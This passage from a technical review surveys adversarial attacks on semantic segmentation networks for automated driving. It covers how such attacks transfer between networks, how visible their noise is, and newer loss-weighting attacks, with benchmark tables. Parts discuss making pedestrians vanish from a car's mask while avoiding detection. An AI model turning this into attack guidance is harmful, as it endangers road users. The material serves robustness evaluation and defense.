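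| FCN-8s on ResNet | 63.5 | 80.3 |
| FCN-8s on VGG | 65.8 | 84.9 |
| DeepLab on VGG | 66.9 | 86.3 |

On the surrogate, the iterative attack reduced mIoU to less than half of what remained after FGSM, but it did much less damage than FGSM on every other network. Kurakin and colleagues had found the same pattern with image classifiers and suspected that the iterative attack overfits to one set of weights. The attacks also differ in that only FGSM is untargeted, so the number of steps may not explain the whole gap.

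Image size matters too. When Arnab and colleagues computed the iterative attack on half-size images, the FCN and DeepLab networks in the table kept at least 98% of their clean mIoU at full size. The attack worked somewhat better with a surrogate that processes three sizes at once, leaving the three other networks with 74% to 81%. That is still far above the 15% and 26% that the two FCN versions kept when the attacker had their weights.

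Knowing the target network's weights isn't always an advantage. Arnab and colleagues found that FGSM noise computed on plain FCN-8s did more damage to CRF-RNN than noise computed on CRF-RNN itself, because CRF-RNN's confident predictions give FGSM a weak gradient.

*Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) also reports that existing attacks transfer poorly. A perturbation computed on DeepLabv3 failed against the closely related DeepLabv3+. The paper notes that better transfer would also let an attacker save computation by computing the noise on a small network and using it on a large one, even when the large network's weights are available.

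### Better transfer at a higher price

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, disputed the pessimistic view of transfer. They first varied the number of attack steps. On surrogate models with a ResNet base, the perturbation began to overfit after about five steps, and further steps made it transfer worse. On FCN-8s with a VGG base, they saw no overfitting even after 10,000 steps, but transfer was still limited. They attributed the limited transfer to segmentation networks recognising objects at different scales.

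Their remedy, dynamic scaling, resizes the image and its labels by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 before each step. The perturbation then has to work at many sizes. They used an untargeted attack with a budget of about 8 grey levels, and these are some of their mIoU scores on Cityscapes, in per cent:

| Surrogate | Network attacked | Clean | Fixed size | Dynamic scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
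| FCN-8s, VGG-16 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 63.0 | 22.4 | 7.4 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | FCN-8s, VGG-16 | 59.3 | 24.1 | 10.5 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 63.0 | 24.2 | 8.0 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | DeepLabv3, ResNet-50 | 63.5 | 5.1 | 1.4 |

The numbers after VGG and ResNet give the depth of the base network in layers. In the last two rows, noise computed on PSPNet did far more damage to a DeepLabv3 with the same base than to a PSPNet with a deeper base. Guessing the right base network may therefore matter more to an attacker than guessing the right segmentation design, possibly because networks with the same base often start training from the same published weights.

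Even the fixed-size attack did more damage here than expected from the transfer tests by Arnab and colleagues, partly because of the dataset. On Pascal VOC, the same fixed-size attack from PSPNet left FCN-8s with 64% of its clean mIoU, compared with 41% on Cityscapes. The fixed-size scores also slightly overstate the attack's strength, because Gu and colleagues report the step count that transferred best, and a real attacker couldn't see the results on the target network to choose it.

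Dynamic scaling takes a lot of computation. Gu and colleagues report scores after 1,000 steps, although they say that transfer was already good after 200. At the estimated 158 milliseconds per step, one image takes about 32 seconds for 200 steps and 158 seconds for 1,000, roughly as long as the old L-BFGS attack.

SegTrans aims for transfer in only ten iterations. Song and colleagues argue that segmentation networks use the surroundings of an object to correct errors, for example by recognising a motorcycle more easily with a rider on it. Their attack therefore hides most of the image from the surrogate while it computes the noise:

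1. Divide the image into 16 equal regions.
2. Keep one randomly placed square, 32 pixels wide, in each region and set everything else to black.
3. Repeat this to get five masked copies, and use the gradients from all five to update the perturbation.

The masks change in every iteration, so the noise can't rely on the layout of the whole scene. The final perturbation covers the unmasked image. At ε = 8 on Cityscapes, the target networks had these mIoU scores left, calculated from the losses that Song and colleagues report:

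| Attack | DeepLabv3+ (clean 64.1%), surrogate PSPNet | PSPNet (clean 60.6%), surrogate FCN |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 25.6% | 41.9% |
| Dynamic scaling | 18.2% | 29.8% |
| EBAD, which uses several surrogates together | 12.6% | 22.3% |
| SegTrans | 9.7% | 11.1% |

SegTrans lowered the mIoU by at least 33 percentage points across all combinations of twelve surrogate and twelve target networks on Cityscapes. It was about twice as fast as EBAD, the strongest of the earlier segmentation attacks in this comparison.

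Two details make SegTrans's lead over the other methods less certain. First, Song and colleagues gave every attack the same settings. Their "D-Scaling" appears to be the method of Gu and colleagues, which needs hundreds of iterations, but it ran for only ten. Second, SegTrans used far more of its noise budget than PGD. Its typical change was 7.5 grey levels out of the permitted 8 (a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30.6 decibels), while PGD's was only 3.2 (38 decibels). Larger steps might have helped PGD. However, EBAD did well with as little noise as PGD, so noise alone doesn't determine how well an attack transfers.

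Gu and colleagues also gave the attacker an advantage by training the surrogate and target networks on the same dataset with the same classes. A carmaker will usually have trained its network on private recordings, perhaps with different classes. Metzen and colleagues used different images, from CamVid, in their test, but this doesn't establish how well attacks transfer between networks with different training data.

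### Does hiding one class transfer?

All the successful attacks above damage the segmentation in general. To hide pedestrians from an unknown network, a perturbation must change the labels the network predicts for the pedestrian pixels and leave the other labels as they were. It can fail by having no effect, which hides nobody, or by wrecking the whole mask, which loses the plausible street around the pedestrians. The mIoU can't show whether an attack has met both conditions.

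Metzen and colleagues didn't report a transfer test for their pedestrian pattern, and neither Gu and colleagues nor Song and colleagues tested hiding a class. The closest test is the fixed-mask pattern on PSPNet, where the damage transferred but the intended mask did not. That task was harder than hiding pedestrians because every pixel had to take a prescribed label, usually different from its original one, whereas with a nearest-neighbour target most pixels only have to keep their original label.

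Research on image classifiers supports the distinction between causing an error and choosing which error occurs. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) compared its attack with an earlier one on classifiers whose weights the attacker didn't have. The two attacks caused errors about equally often, but the new one produced the chosen class much more often. A high error rate is therefore weak evidence of control, though better methods can improve control. Attacking a classifier is also easier than attacking the segmentation of a street scene, because only one label has to change.

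Universal noise faces the same difficulty and must also work for every image. *PB-UAP* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the SegTrans group, claims strong transfer between segmentation networks for a universal attack. But *UniAda* (2026) found only weak transfer for universal noise between two end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images directly into driving commands. For universal patches, which cover only part of the image, *OmniPatch* (Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) describes reliable transfer across segmentation designs as a problem that earlier work had not solved.

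On present evidence, an attacker probably needs the weights of the target network, or of a very similar one, to remove pedestrians from the predicted mask and keep the rest of the street believable. An attacker who doesn't mind ruining the mask needs to know much less about the network, and the pedestrians may still disappear.

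## Why are the attacks hard to notice?

An observer could notice an attack in the camera image, if the noise is visible, or in the segmentation mask, if the labels make no sense for a street. Metzen and colleagues call an attack inconspicuous only if people monitoring the system would miss it in both places, at least at a brief look. The least-likely-class and nearest-neighbour attacks add similar noise at the same budget, so they differ mainly in how the mask looks.

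### What the budget means on a screen

With ε = 8, each colour value can change by up to 8 of 255 levels, or 3.1% of the range. A mid-grey pixel with the values 120, 120 and 120 could become 128, 112 and 128, a grey with a slight purple tint.

Image engineers usually express the strength of noise as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). It compares the full brightness range with the root mean square (RMS) of the changes, in decibels:

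$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{255}{\text{RMS}(r)}$$

The one-step attacks move practically every value by the full ε, so the RMS is also ε. For ε = 8, 255/8 is 31.9, the logarithm of 31.9 is 1.503, and the PSNR is 30.1 dB. A higher PSNR means less noise, and doubling ε lowers it by 6 dB:

| Budget ε | Share of the brightness range | PSNR if every value moves by ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 48.1 dB |
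| 2 | 0.8% | 42.1 dB |
| 4 | 1.6% | 36.1 dB |
| 8 | 3.1% | 30.1 dB |
| 10 | 3.9% | 28.1 dB |
| 32 | 12.5% | 18.0 dB |

Iterative attacks often leave many values short of the limit, so their noise can be weaker than the table suggests.

Researchers who looked at their own attacked images disagree about the ε at which the noise becomes visible. Arnab and colleagues needed a careful look to see it at ε = 8, but they call a perturbation with ε = 4 imperceptible in one passage and visible to the naked eye in another. Fischer and colleagues found the noise hard to detect at ε = 10, which agrees with what Metzen and colleagues saw. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) puts the threshold for this type of noise at about 15.

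By contrast, *Demiguise Attack* (2021) describes the multi-coloured noise of such attacks as very obvious to people. It proposes a rival attack meant to be less visible, which gives its researchers a reason to be strict. All of these judgements are the researchers' own impressions, and they knew what to look for.

### What observers noticed

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how strong a perturbation must be before people notice it. Their 42 participants saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels square, and used the arrow keys to strengthen the perturbation step by step until the image looked just noticeably different from the original.

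FGSM noise changed the panda image by a median total of 1,068,581 grey levels across 268,203 colour values, or about 4 grey levels per value. That is half the budget at which Arnab and colleagues had to look carefully to notice the noise.

The test conditions made the perturbation easier to notice than it would be in practice. Participants knew that the image would change, could return to the original at any time, and spent about a minute on each trial. Someone who sees only the attacked frame has to tell the perturbation from ordinary camera noise.

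Street images are also larger, and a screen may show them at reduced size. If each screen pixel averages four image pixels with independent changes of 8 grey levels up or down, the typical change drops to 4. The universal patterns from Metzen and colleagues would probably weaken less, because their edges extend over many pixels.

### Why ε is a poor measure of visibility

Sen and colleagues also tested changes that brighten dark values and darken bright ones by the same amount, which lowers the contrast. The median thresholds varied widely:

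| Image | Change | Just noticeable at |
|---|---|---|
| Panda | FGSM noise over the whole image | about 4 grey levels |
| Panda | Lower contrast over the whole image | 9.5 |
| Panda | Lower contrast in a central square of 101 × 101 pixels | 6 |
| Cat | Lower contrast in a central square of 101 × 101 pixels | 12 |
| Cat | Lower contrast in a central block of 8 × 12 pixels | 35 |
| Cat | 288 red values at scattered pixels | 62 |
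| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 |

The maximum norm does not match human perception. If it did, all the thresholds for one photograph would be equal, but those for the cat photograph range from 12 to 62. The norm measures only the largest change, not how many values change, where they are or what pattern they form.

In the panda image, participants noticed a change to the central square sooner than the same change to the whole image. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's edge made the change easier to see. Noise that covers only the pedestrians, which Fischer and colleagues tested, could also be easier to notice, because it may have a visible outline and lies where people are likely to look.

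The PSNR has the same weakness. On the macaw image, participants noticed the noise from PGD, the iterative attack, at a PSNR of about 42 dB, but they didn't notice reduced contrast until the PSNR fell to about 29.5 dB. (These figures are converted from the Euclidean lengths that Sen and colleagues report.) So an image with a PSNR of 30 dB can look unchanged or noisy, depending on how its pixels were changed.

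No other pixel norm fitted the participants' judgements either, although the 3-norm, which adds up the cubes of the changes, came closest. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 observers' ranking of altered traffic signs and other small images also differed from a ranking by total absolute change. Norms can also be far too strict. For example, a slight rotation is almost invisible to people but produces a large norm (*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, 2022).

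Comparing images through a neural network may work better. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested LPIPS, a distance based on a network's internal activations. With AlexNet, an early image classifier, LPIPS correlated at 0.94 with human perception of several types of attack. Sen and colleagues got a poor match from the last hidden layer of Inception v3, so the choice of network and layers evidently matters.

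### Flat sky and rough asphalt

Noise is easier to see on a smooth surface than on a textured one, an effect vision scientists call contrast masking. In a patch of clear sky, neighbouring pixel values might have a standard deviation of 1 grey level. Adding independent noise of 8 grey levels up or down raises the standard deviation about eightfold, to √(1 + 64) ≈ 8.1. In foliage with a standard deviation of 30, the same noise raises it by only 3.5%, to √(900 + 64) ≈ 31.

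In a street scene, noise is harder to see on trees, cobbles, gravel and rough asphalt than on sky, painted car bodies and plain walls. The budget ε allows the same change at every pixel, so the sky is usually a good place to look for an attack. An attacker could make the noise harder to spot by adding less of it there.

This explanation is based on general knowledge of vision. Sen and colleagues used animal photographs and didn't compare smooth and textured areas, so their thresholds can't be applied directly to road images.

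### Damage from changes that no one could see

Arnab and colleagues also attacked networks with ε = 0.25, which raises a colour value of 120 to at most 120.25. An ordinary 8-bit image stores that as 120, so the attacked image and the original are usually identical once rounded. Yet Arnab and colleagues report that every network lost at least 9% of its IoU under each attack.

Their tables support this figure for Cityscapes, where the losses were larger, but not for every attack on Pascal VOC. Under the least-likely-class attack, the score of the DeepLab version that processes three image sizes fell only from 73.9% to 71.5%, a relative loss of about 3%.

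The attack could do damage because the networks received unrounded values. An attacker would therefore have to change the values after the last rounding step, just before they enter the network. If a car's software passed 12-bit values to the network, however, a change of a quarter of an 8-bit grey level would survive rounding. Each 8-bit level corresponds to 16 levels at 12 bits, so the change would be 4 whole levels.

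A budget of ε = 1 gives better evidence that an invisible attack is practical, because an 8-bit image can store a change of one whole grey level. This is a quarter of the change at which people noticed FGSM noise on the panda. At this budget, the one-step least-likely-class attack left the six Cityscapes networks with between 45% of their clean mIoU (ENet, which fell from 53.4% to 24.2%) and 74% (PSPNet, which fell from 74.4% to 55.0%).

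Hiding pedestrians with a universal pattern takes more noise. The pattern from Metzen and colleagues hid most pedestrian pixels at ε = 5 but not at ε = 2. An ε of 5 grey levels is slightly above the threshold for FGSM noise on the panda, although the patterns and images differ.

### Whether the mask looks like a street

The least-likely-class attack is not designed to produce a believable mask, and the result may be broken into regions that no street contains. An observer can tell that such a mask is wrong without seeing the photograph. A program could do the same with a crude rule, such as that most of the area just in front of the car should be road. The car would still have no usable segmentation of the scene, but it could at least slow down or rely on other sensors.

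The nearest-neighbour attack gives no such warning. After it removes a pedestrian, the mask shows an empty pavement below a building, which is common in real streets. Bär and colleagues describe their results on ICNet as dangerously plausible. The mask satisfies the rule about the road, and an observer would have to compare it with the photograph to notice that the pedestrian is missing.

Even a successful attack can leave traces. Cityscapes labels riders and bicycles separately, so hiding only the riders could leave an upright bicycle in the middle of the road in the segmentation. A bicycle without a rider is less suspicious near a pavement, where it could be parked.

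Universal noise is easier to use on a moving car than noise computed for each image, but it damages more of the background and so produces less convincing masks. Metzen and colleagues admit that closer inspection of their pedestrian-free masks "would probably raise suspicion", because the masks look relatively uneven. Still, masks predicted from clean images contain mistakes too, and someone used to them might take a few odd patches for ordinary errors.

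### Nobody watches the frames

Sen and colleagues write that small perturbations are usually justified by assuming that someone inspects each image before the classifier receives it. In a self-driving car, nobody inspects the frames, because the camera sends them straight to a computer. A passenger sees the street through the windscreen, without the perturbation.

The passenger doesn't see the digital image that the car processes, so an attacker who can change it doesn't need to keep the noise invisible to deceive the car. The limit on noise strength, called the budget, is still useful for comparing attacks, and a low budget may help an attacker avoid automatic checks. But programs can examine every pixel or look for patterns that a person would miss, such as the spatial consistency studied in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*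 (2018).

Investigators might look at the images later, for example after an accident. If the car had stored the attacked frames, they would see a clear photograph of a pedestrian and a mask that leaves the pedestrian out. They could easily take this for an ordinary network error, since segmentation networks also miss people on clean images. Visible noise or a broken mask would give them a reason to suspect an attack.

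### Whether a missing pedestrian shows up over time

A video gives an observer more information than a single frame. At 20 frames per second, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves only 7.5 centimetres between frames. If the pedestrian's label disappears from one frame to the next and no car or wall has come between the pedestrian and the camera, something has gone wrong.

Driving software commonly uses a tracker, which links detections of the same object across frames. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) explains that a tracker keeps an object until it has gone undetected for a set number of frames, so that an occasional miss doesn't delete it. An attack has to last longer than this to make the tracker drop the object. If the limit is 10 frames, the attacker must hide the pedestrian continuously for half a second.

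Hiding a pedestrian in many consecutive frames can be much harder than hiding them once. If an attack succeeds in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, the probability of ten successes in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With success in 99% of frames, it is about 90%. But consecutive frames look alike, so failures will tend to cluster, and long runs of successes are probably more common than they would be if frames were independent.

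Sudden changes in predictions also happen without an attack. *Spatio-Temporal Attention for Consistent Video Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving* (2026) defines temporal consistency as smooth and stable predictions over successive frames, and lists motion blur and varying frame rates among the difficulties. A check that flagged every vanished label would produce many false alarms, while a more tolerant one would miss short attacks.

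If the attack is already running when the pedestrian comes into view, the pedestrian's label never appears, so there is no sudden disappearance to notice. Nearest-neighbour masks follow the clean ones from frame to frame, so a perfect sequence would show an empty pavement moving past at the right speed, with no jumps to reveal the attack. In practice, leftover fragments of the pedestrian might flicker. Metzen et al., Fischer et al. and Bär et al. all showed their results on separate images, so it isn't known how smooth the attacked masks would be in a video.

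Other evidence can contradict the mask even when the masks change smoothly over time. *AD$^2$* (2026), for example, proposes a detector that compares overlapping camera views as well as successive moments. A pedestrian missing from one camera's mask may still appear in another's.

Using several frames as input doesn't rule out an attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* (2022) tested universal noise and patches on a detector that combines information over time, and considered adversarial training to make it more robust. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) makes consistency over time one of the attacker's aims. The attack targets driving models that process video and text, so the paper doesn't show that the same approach would hide a pedestrian from a segmentation network.

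Averaging video frames should expose universal noise, because the pattern stays fixed while the street moves. Suppose the colour value at one position varies with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels over a drive. Averaging 400 frames from different streets would reduce this variation to 50/√400, or 2.5 grey levels, while a fixed change of 10 would remain at full strength. The average would still contain broad features such as a bright sky and a dark road, but fine noise should stand out against them. Noise computed afresh for every frame would mostly average out, but an attacker would struggle to compute it in time.

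## How do newer segmentation attacks improve on these two?

Most of the newer attacks keep the gradient, the sign function and the budget ε, but change how much each pixel counts in the loss. They are mainly untargeted and meant to corrupt the whole mask, so they are successors to the least-likely-class attack more than to the nearest-neighbour attack.

### Pixels that are already wrong

Once an untargeted attack has given a pixel a wrong label, raising that pixel's loss further gains the attacker nothing, but the pixel stays in the average and even gains influence. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, prove this with limits on the gradient g of one pixel's loss with respect to its logits. With K classes and a probability p for the correct class:

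$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p)^2 \;\le\; \|g\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p)^2 + (1-p)$$

Both limits rise as p falls, so the most confidently wrong pixels tend to have the largest gradients.

Take two pixels and a network with only two classes. The prediction at each pixel then depends on its margin, the logit of the correct class minus that of the other. Partway through an attack, pixel A is confidently wrong and pixel B is still right. Suppose that raising one colour value by one grey level changes their margins as follows:

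| Pixel | p | Loss | Gradient for the margin | Change in margin | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong | 0.01 | 4.61 | −0.99 | +0.005 | −0.00495 |
| B, right | 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.10 | −0.020 | +0.00200 |

The changes in loss add up to −0.00295, so the attack lowers the colour value, which makes B harder to flip. Raising it would have been better, because A would need more than 900 such increases to become correct again, while B would need only about 110 to become wrong.

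The least-likely-class attack has a similar problem. Suppose a road pixel has probabilities of 0.95 for pavement, 0.04 for road and 0.01 for sky, its target. The label is already wrong, but the gradient for the sky logit still has a magnitude of 0.99, so the pixel continues to have a strong influence on the perturbation. The nearest-neighbour attack suffers less from this because a pixel's influence falls as the probability of its target label rises, and the confidence cut-off from Metzen and colleagues then removes the pixel from the loss.

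Taking the sign of the gradient doesn't help, because the attack does so only after adding up the gradients of all pixels. This also holds for PGD, on which most of the newer attacks build. PGD's update is usually defined with the sign function. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, and Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, both write it this way and cite Madry and colleagues for PGD. Maag and colleagues depart from this definition when they write that PGD follows the gradient itself and not only its signs. PGD differs from iterative FGSM in its random starting point, as Maag and Fischer (2023) state in *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*.

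### Leaving wrong pixels out of the loss

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only the pixels that still have the correct label at each step. It stops when none are left or when it reaches its iteration limit. DAG's loss is based on the margin between class scores. Croce and colleagues apply the same kind of mask to cross-entropy:

$$J_{\text{masked}} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \mathbb{1}\big[m_i(x) = y_i\big] \cdot J_{\text{cls}}\big(P(\cdot \mid i, x),\, y_i\big)$$

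In the example, only B now counts, and the attack raises the colour value.

The drawback is that nothing holds a wrong pixel in place once it has left the loss. Later steps can make it correct again, and the attack then has to flip it a second time. Gu and colleagues, the group behind dynamic scaling, found that ignoring wrong pixels altogether works poorly for this reason. Their attack, SegPGD, gives the right pixels (R) and the wrong pixels (W) separate weights, which change over the T steps:

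$$J_t = \frac{1-\lambda_t}{|I|} \sum_{i \in R} J_i + \frac{\lambda_t}{|I|} \sum_{i \in W} J_i, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

In a ten-step attack, λ rises from 0 to 0.45, so the first step counts only the correctly classified pixels and the last weights both groups almost equally. If the probabilities in the example stayed the same throughout, SegPGD would raise the colour value in the first six steps and lower it in the last four.

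Croce and colleagues nevertheless had success with the full mask, which left the lowest pixel accuracy of the five single attacks they compared in 11 of 18 tests. Its lead was clearest at large budgets. They conjecture that a large budget pushes misclassified pixels so far from the correct class that few return, while a small one leaves many near the boundary. This could explain the disagreement.

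Maag and Fischer drop a pixel from the loss only when the network gives a wrong class a probability of at least 0.75, so uncertain wrong pixels still count. This improved both one-step and iterative FGSM on Cityscapes and Pascal VOC. PGD improved most, with its attack pixel success rate rising by up to 62.5 percentage points. Plain PGD did badly on Cityscapes because it often pushed a whole image towards one wrong class, and when that failed, few pixels changed.

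The change adds very little running time. For DeepLabv3+ on Cityscapes, 20 steps of iterative FGSM took 3.07 seconds per image with it and 3.01 without. In a separate test on Pascal VOC, the same loss raised the success rate by up to 26.6 points over another scheme, which weights pixels by their certified radius, the distance within which a perturbation provably can't change the label. That scheme was also slower because it had to calculate the radius.

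### Weighting pixels by confidence

Other attacks keep every pixel in the loss and gradually adjust each pixel's weight. According to Matyasko and colleagues, CosPGD, an attack by Agnihotri and colleagues, multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the original and the attacked output. A pixel whose prediction has already changed has a low similarity, so it gets little weight.

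Croce and colleagues get a similar effect by replacing cross-entropy with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Its gradient disappears as p approaches 0. Compared with cross-entropy, it multiplies a pixel's gradient by:

$$w(p) = \frac{p}{2} \ln \frac{1+p}{p}$$

With this choice, a pixel that the segmentation network confidently misclassifies produces almost no gradient, so the attack can work on the other pixels. The choice would be poor against an image classifier, because an attacker who wanted to change a confident wrong prediction would have almost no gradient to follow.

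Maag and Fischer's second scheme gives more weight to uncertain pixels, which should be easier to flip. They measure uncertainty by the entropy E, which is highest when all classes are equally probable, and multiply each pixel's loss by e^E. Three other measures of uncertainty performed almost as well. But entropy weighting was generally less effective than dropping confidently wrong pixels, and combining the two did not improve the results further.

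TsallisPGD makes the weighting adjustable through a parameter q:

$$J_q = \frac{1 - p^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

As q approaches 1, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For lower values, it multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by p to the power 1 − q, which is tiny for confidently wrong pixels. Matyasko and colleagues calculate that the gradient is strongest at around p = (1 − q)/(2 − q). No fixed q was best for every network and budget, so they raise it steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack. The gradient is therefore strongest for pixels with p near 0.75 at first, and for pixels with lower p later.

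The two-pixel example shows how much these schemes differ. The CosPGD figures assume that the original output gave the correct class a probability close to 1 and that the weight stays fixed while the attack computes the gradient.

| Loss | Weight of A (wrong) | Weight of B (right) | Attack moves the colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | down |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 1 | up |
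| SegPGD, first of ten steps | 0 | 1 | up |
| SegPGD, last of ten steps | 0.45 | 0.55 | down |
| Entropy weighting | 1.06 | 1.38 | down |
| CosPGD | 0.01 | 0.99 | up |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.02 | 0.34 | up |
| TsallisPGD, q = −2 | 0.000001 | 0.73 | up |

The entropy weighting gives B more weight than A, but far too little to offset A's larger gradient. That may be why the weighting helped less than dropping pixels that were misclassified with high confidence.

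*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents EroSeg, an attack from the group behind SegTrans. EroSeg first selects correctly labelled pixels with a confidence below 0.8. It then raises the threshold to 0.91 after one step, 0.96 after two and 0.98 after three, so that errors spread from uncertain pixels to their more stable neighbours. In the paper's tests, attacking only the pixels with a confidence of 1 had little effect.

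TsallisPGD and EroSeg begin with similar pixels, but TsallisPGD then moves towards misclassified pixels, while EroSeg moves towards the correctly classified pixels with the highest confidence. Neither paper tests the other's attack. Song and colleagues compared EroSeg with PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and a fourth attack, RP-PGD, only on Pascal VOC. EroSeg left the lowest mIoU at every number of steps from 3 to 50, and less than 3% after ten steps. This result may not carry over to street scenes, also because EroSeg gives objects more weight than the background class, and Cityscapes has no such class.

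### The same search with six losses

Matyasko and colleagues compare the losses most cleanly, because they ran each for 300 steps and chose step sizes the same way. The table shows PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes after attack, in per cent. DDC-AT is an adversarial training method from Xu and colleagues (2021).

| Loss | Ordinary training, ε = 0.25 | DDC-AT, ε = 0.5 | DDC-AT, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
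| No attack | 68.6 | 64.7 | 64.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 12.9 | 20.0 | 6.4 |
| SegPGD | 9.2 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| CosPGD | 5.8 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 6.5 | 14.3 | 1.8 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 5.0 | 13.9 | 1.6 |
| TsallisPGD | 5.6 | 14.1 | 2.1 |

Every alternative did more damage than plain cross-entropy, but SegPGD improved on it the least. Halfway through the attack, SegPGD still gives a misclassified pixel a third of the weight of a correctly classified one. At that point, TsallisPGD's weights for the two pixels in the example differ by a factor of more than 800.

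Across 21 combinations of dataset, network and budget, TsallisPGD had the best average rank on both pixel accuracy and mIoU. On mIoU, it was best or tied for best in 13 combinations. In the six Cityscapes tests, it tied for best twice and was never the sole best, so masked cross-entropy and CosPGD look at least as good for street scenes.

How an attack searches for a perturbation matters as much as the loss it uses. At ε = 1, a 300-step attack using ordinary cross-entropy reduced the normally trained PSPNet's mIoU to 1.0%. The one-step least-likely-class attack left another copy of PSPNet with 55.0% at the same ε. The copies and test set-ups differ, but most of this gap probably comes from taking many small steps.

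APGD, a version of PGD, improves the search by reducing the step size when progress stalls. Croce and colleagues also shrink the perturbation limit during the attack. The attack runs 30% of its steps at 2ε, 30% at 1.5ε and 40% at ε, cutting the perturbation back to the new limit each time. With ε = 8 and 300 steps, it runs 90 steps at 16 grey levels, 90 at 12 and 120 at 8. This usually did more damage than running all 300 steps at the final limit or restarting the attack three times.

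The benefit of a better search can easily be mistaken for the benefit of a better loss. Croce and colleagues ran CosPGD with ordinary PGD steps against a robustly trained network on Pascal VOC, which reduced mIoU to 26.4% at ε = 12, while their masked cross-entropy with the improved search reduced it to 10.3%. Matyasko and colleagues later used the improved search with both losses on the same type of network, and mIoU was 12.6% with CosPGD and 10.1% with masked cross-entropy.

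### Looking for the smallest perturbation

ALMA prox, which Rony and colleagues published in 2023, turns the problem around. It doesn't fix the budget and maximise the damage, but fixes the damage and minimises the largest change to any colour value:

$$\min_r \|r\|_\infty \quad \text{such that at least 99\% of the pixels are wrong}$$

The attack adds a penalty to the objective for failing to reach 99% and solves the problem with proximal splitting, which handles the penalty and the size of the noise in separate steps. This estimates how much noise a network can withstand, which a test at a single noise budget can't do.

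In tests by Maag and Fischer, ALMA prox mislabelled more than 99% of pixels but took about 65 seconds per Cityscapes image on DeepLabv3+. Iterative FGSM with their modified loss came close to this success rate at ε = 16 in 3 to 5% of the time. ALMA prox also has no fixed limit on its noise, so comparing it with other attacks at a fixed budget may require reducing its perturbation, which weakens it. Croce and colleagues also adapted their own attacks to look for the smallest perturbation, as ALMA prox does, and these outperformed ALMA prox by a wide margin, especially on robustly trained networks.

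### Running several attacks and keeping the worst result

Attacks with different losses expose different weaknesses, so an evaluator can run several on each image and keep the most damaging result. The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) from Croce and colleagues runs 300 steps with each of three losses: Jensen-Shannon, masked cross-entropy and a class-balanced version of masked cross-entropy. These 900 steps per image would take more than two minutes at the speed estimated earlier for ICNet, so SEA is a testing tool and is far too slow to attack a moving car in real time.

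The balanced loss targets mIoU, which weights rare and common classes equally. It divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class. If road covers 30 times as many training pixels as person, a person pixel counts 30 times as much as a road pixel.

Choosing the worst result is simple for pixel accuracy but not for mIoU, which pools the pixels of all images before dividing. SEA starts with the attack that has the lowest overall mIoU, then replaces its result on individual images with another attack's whenever this lowers the overall mIoU. Across the networks and budgets tested, SEA reduced pixel accuracy by up to 17.2 percentage points more than SegPGD and mIoU by up to 10.3 points more, partly because of its better search.

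Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, combine ten attacks, including ALMA prox, DAG with two step sizes, and four attacks from an earlier version of SEA. No attack was best in every case. The strongest on ordinary networks was usually one of their own, which minimises the cosine similarity between the logits and the correct labels. The SEA attacks tended to do better against more robust networks.

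### Networks that only seemed robust

A network that keeps most of its score under the least-likely-class attack may still fail under a stronger one, because a failed attack shows only that this attack, with its loss and number of steps, didn't find a harmful perturbation.

Halmosi and colleagues attacked a DeepLabv3 trained with DDC-AT on Cityscapes at ε = 8. The mIoU, calculated for each image and then averaged, was 49.6% without an attack. DAG with the smaller step size only reduced it to 45.3%, so someone who tested with this attack alone would have concluded that the network was robust. The ten attacks together reduced it to 0.02%.

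The same happened to other adversarially trained networks. For PSPNet on Cityscapes, Halmosi and colleagues report these scores, using the usual mIoU:

| Training images | Clean mIoU | Worst of ten attacks, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 66.3% | 0.00% |
| DDC-AT, half attacked | 63.9% | 0.01% |
| PGD, half attacked | 61.9% | 0.04% |
| SegPGD, half attacked | 59.7% | 0.01% |
| PGD, all attacked | 32.7% | 16.4% |
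| SegPGD, all attacked | 31.2% | 20.3% |

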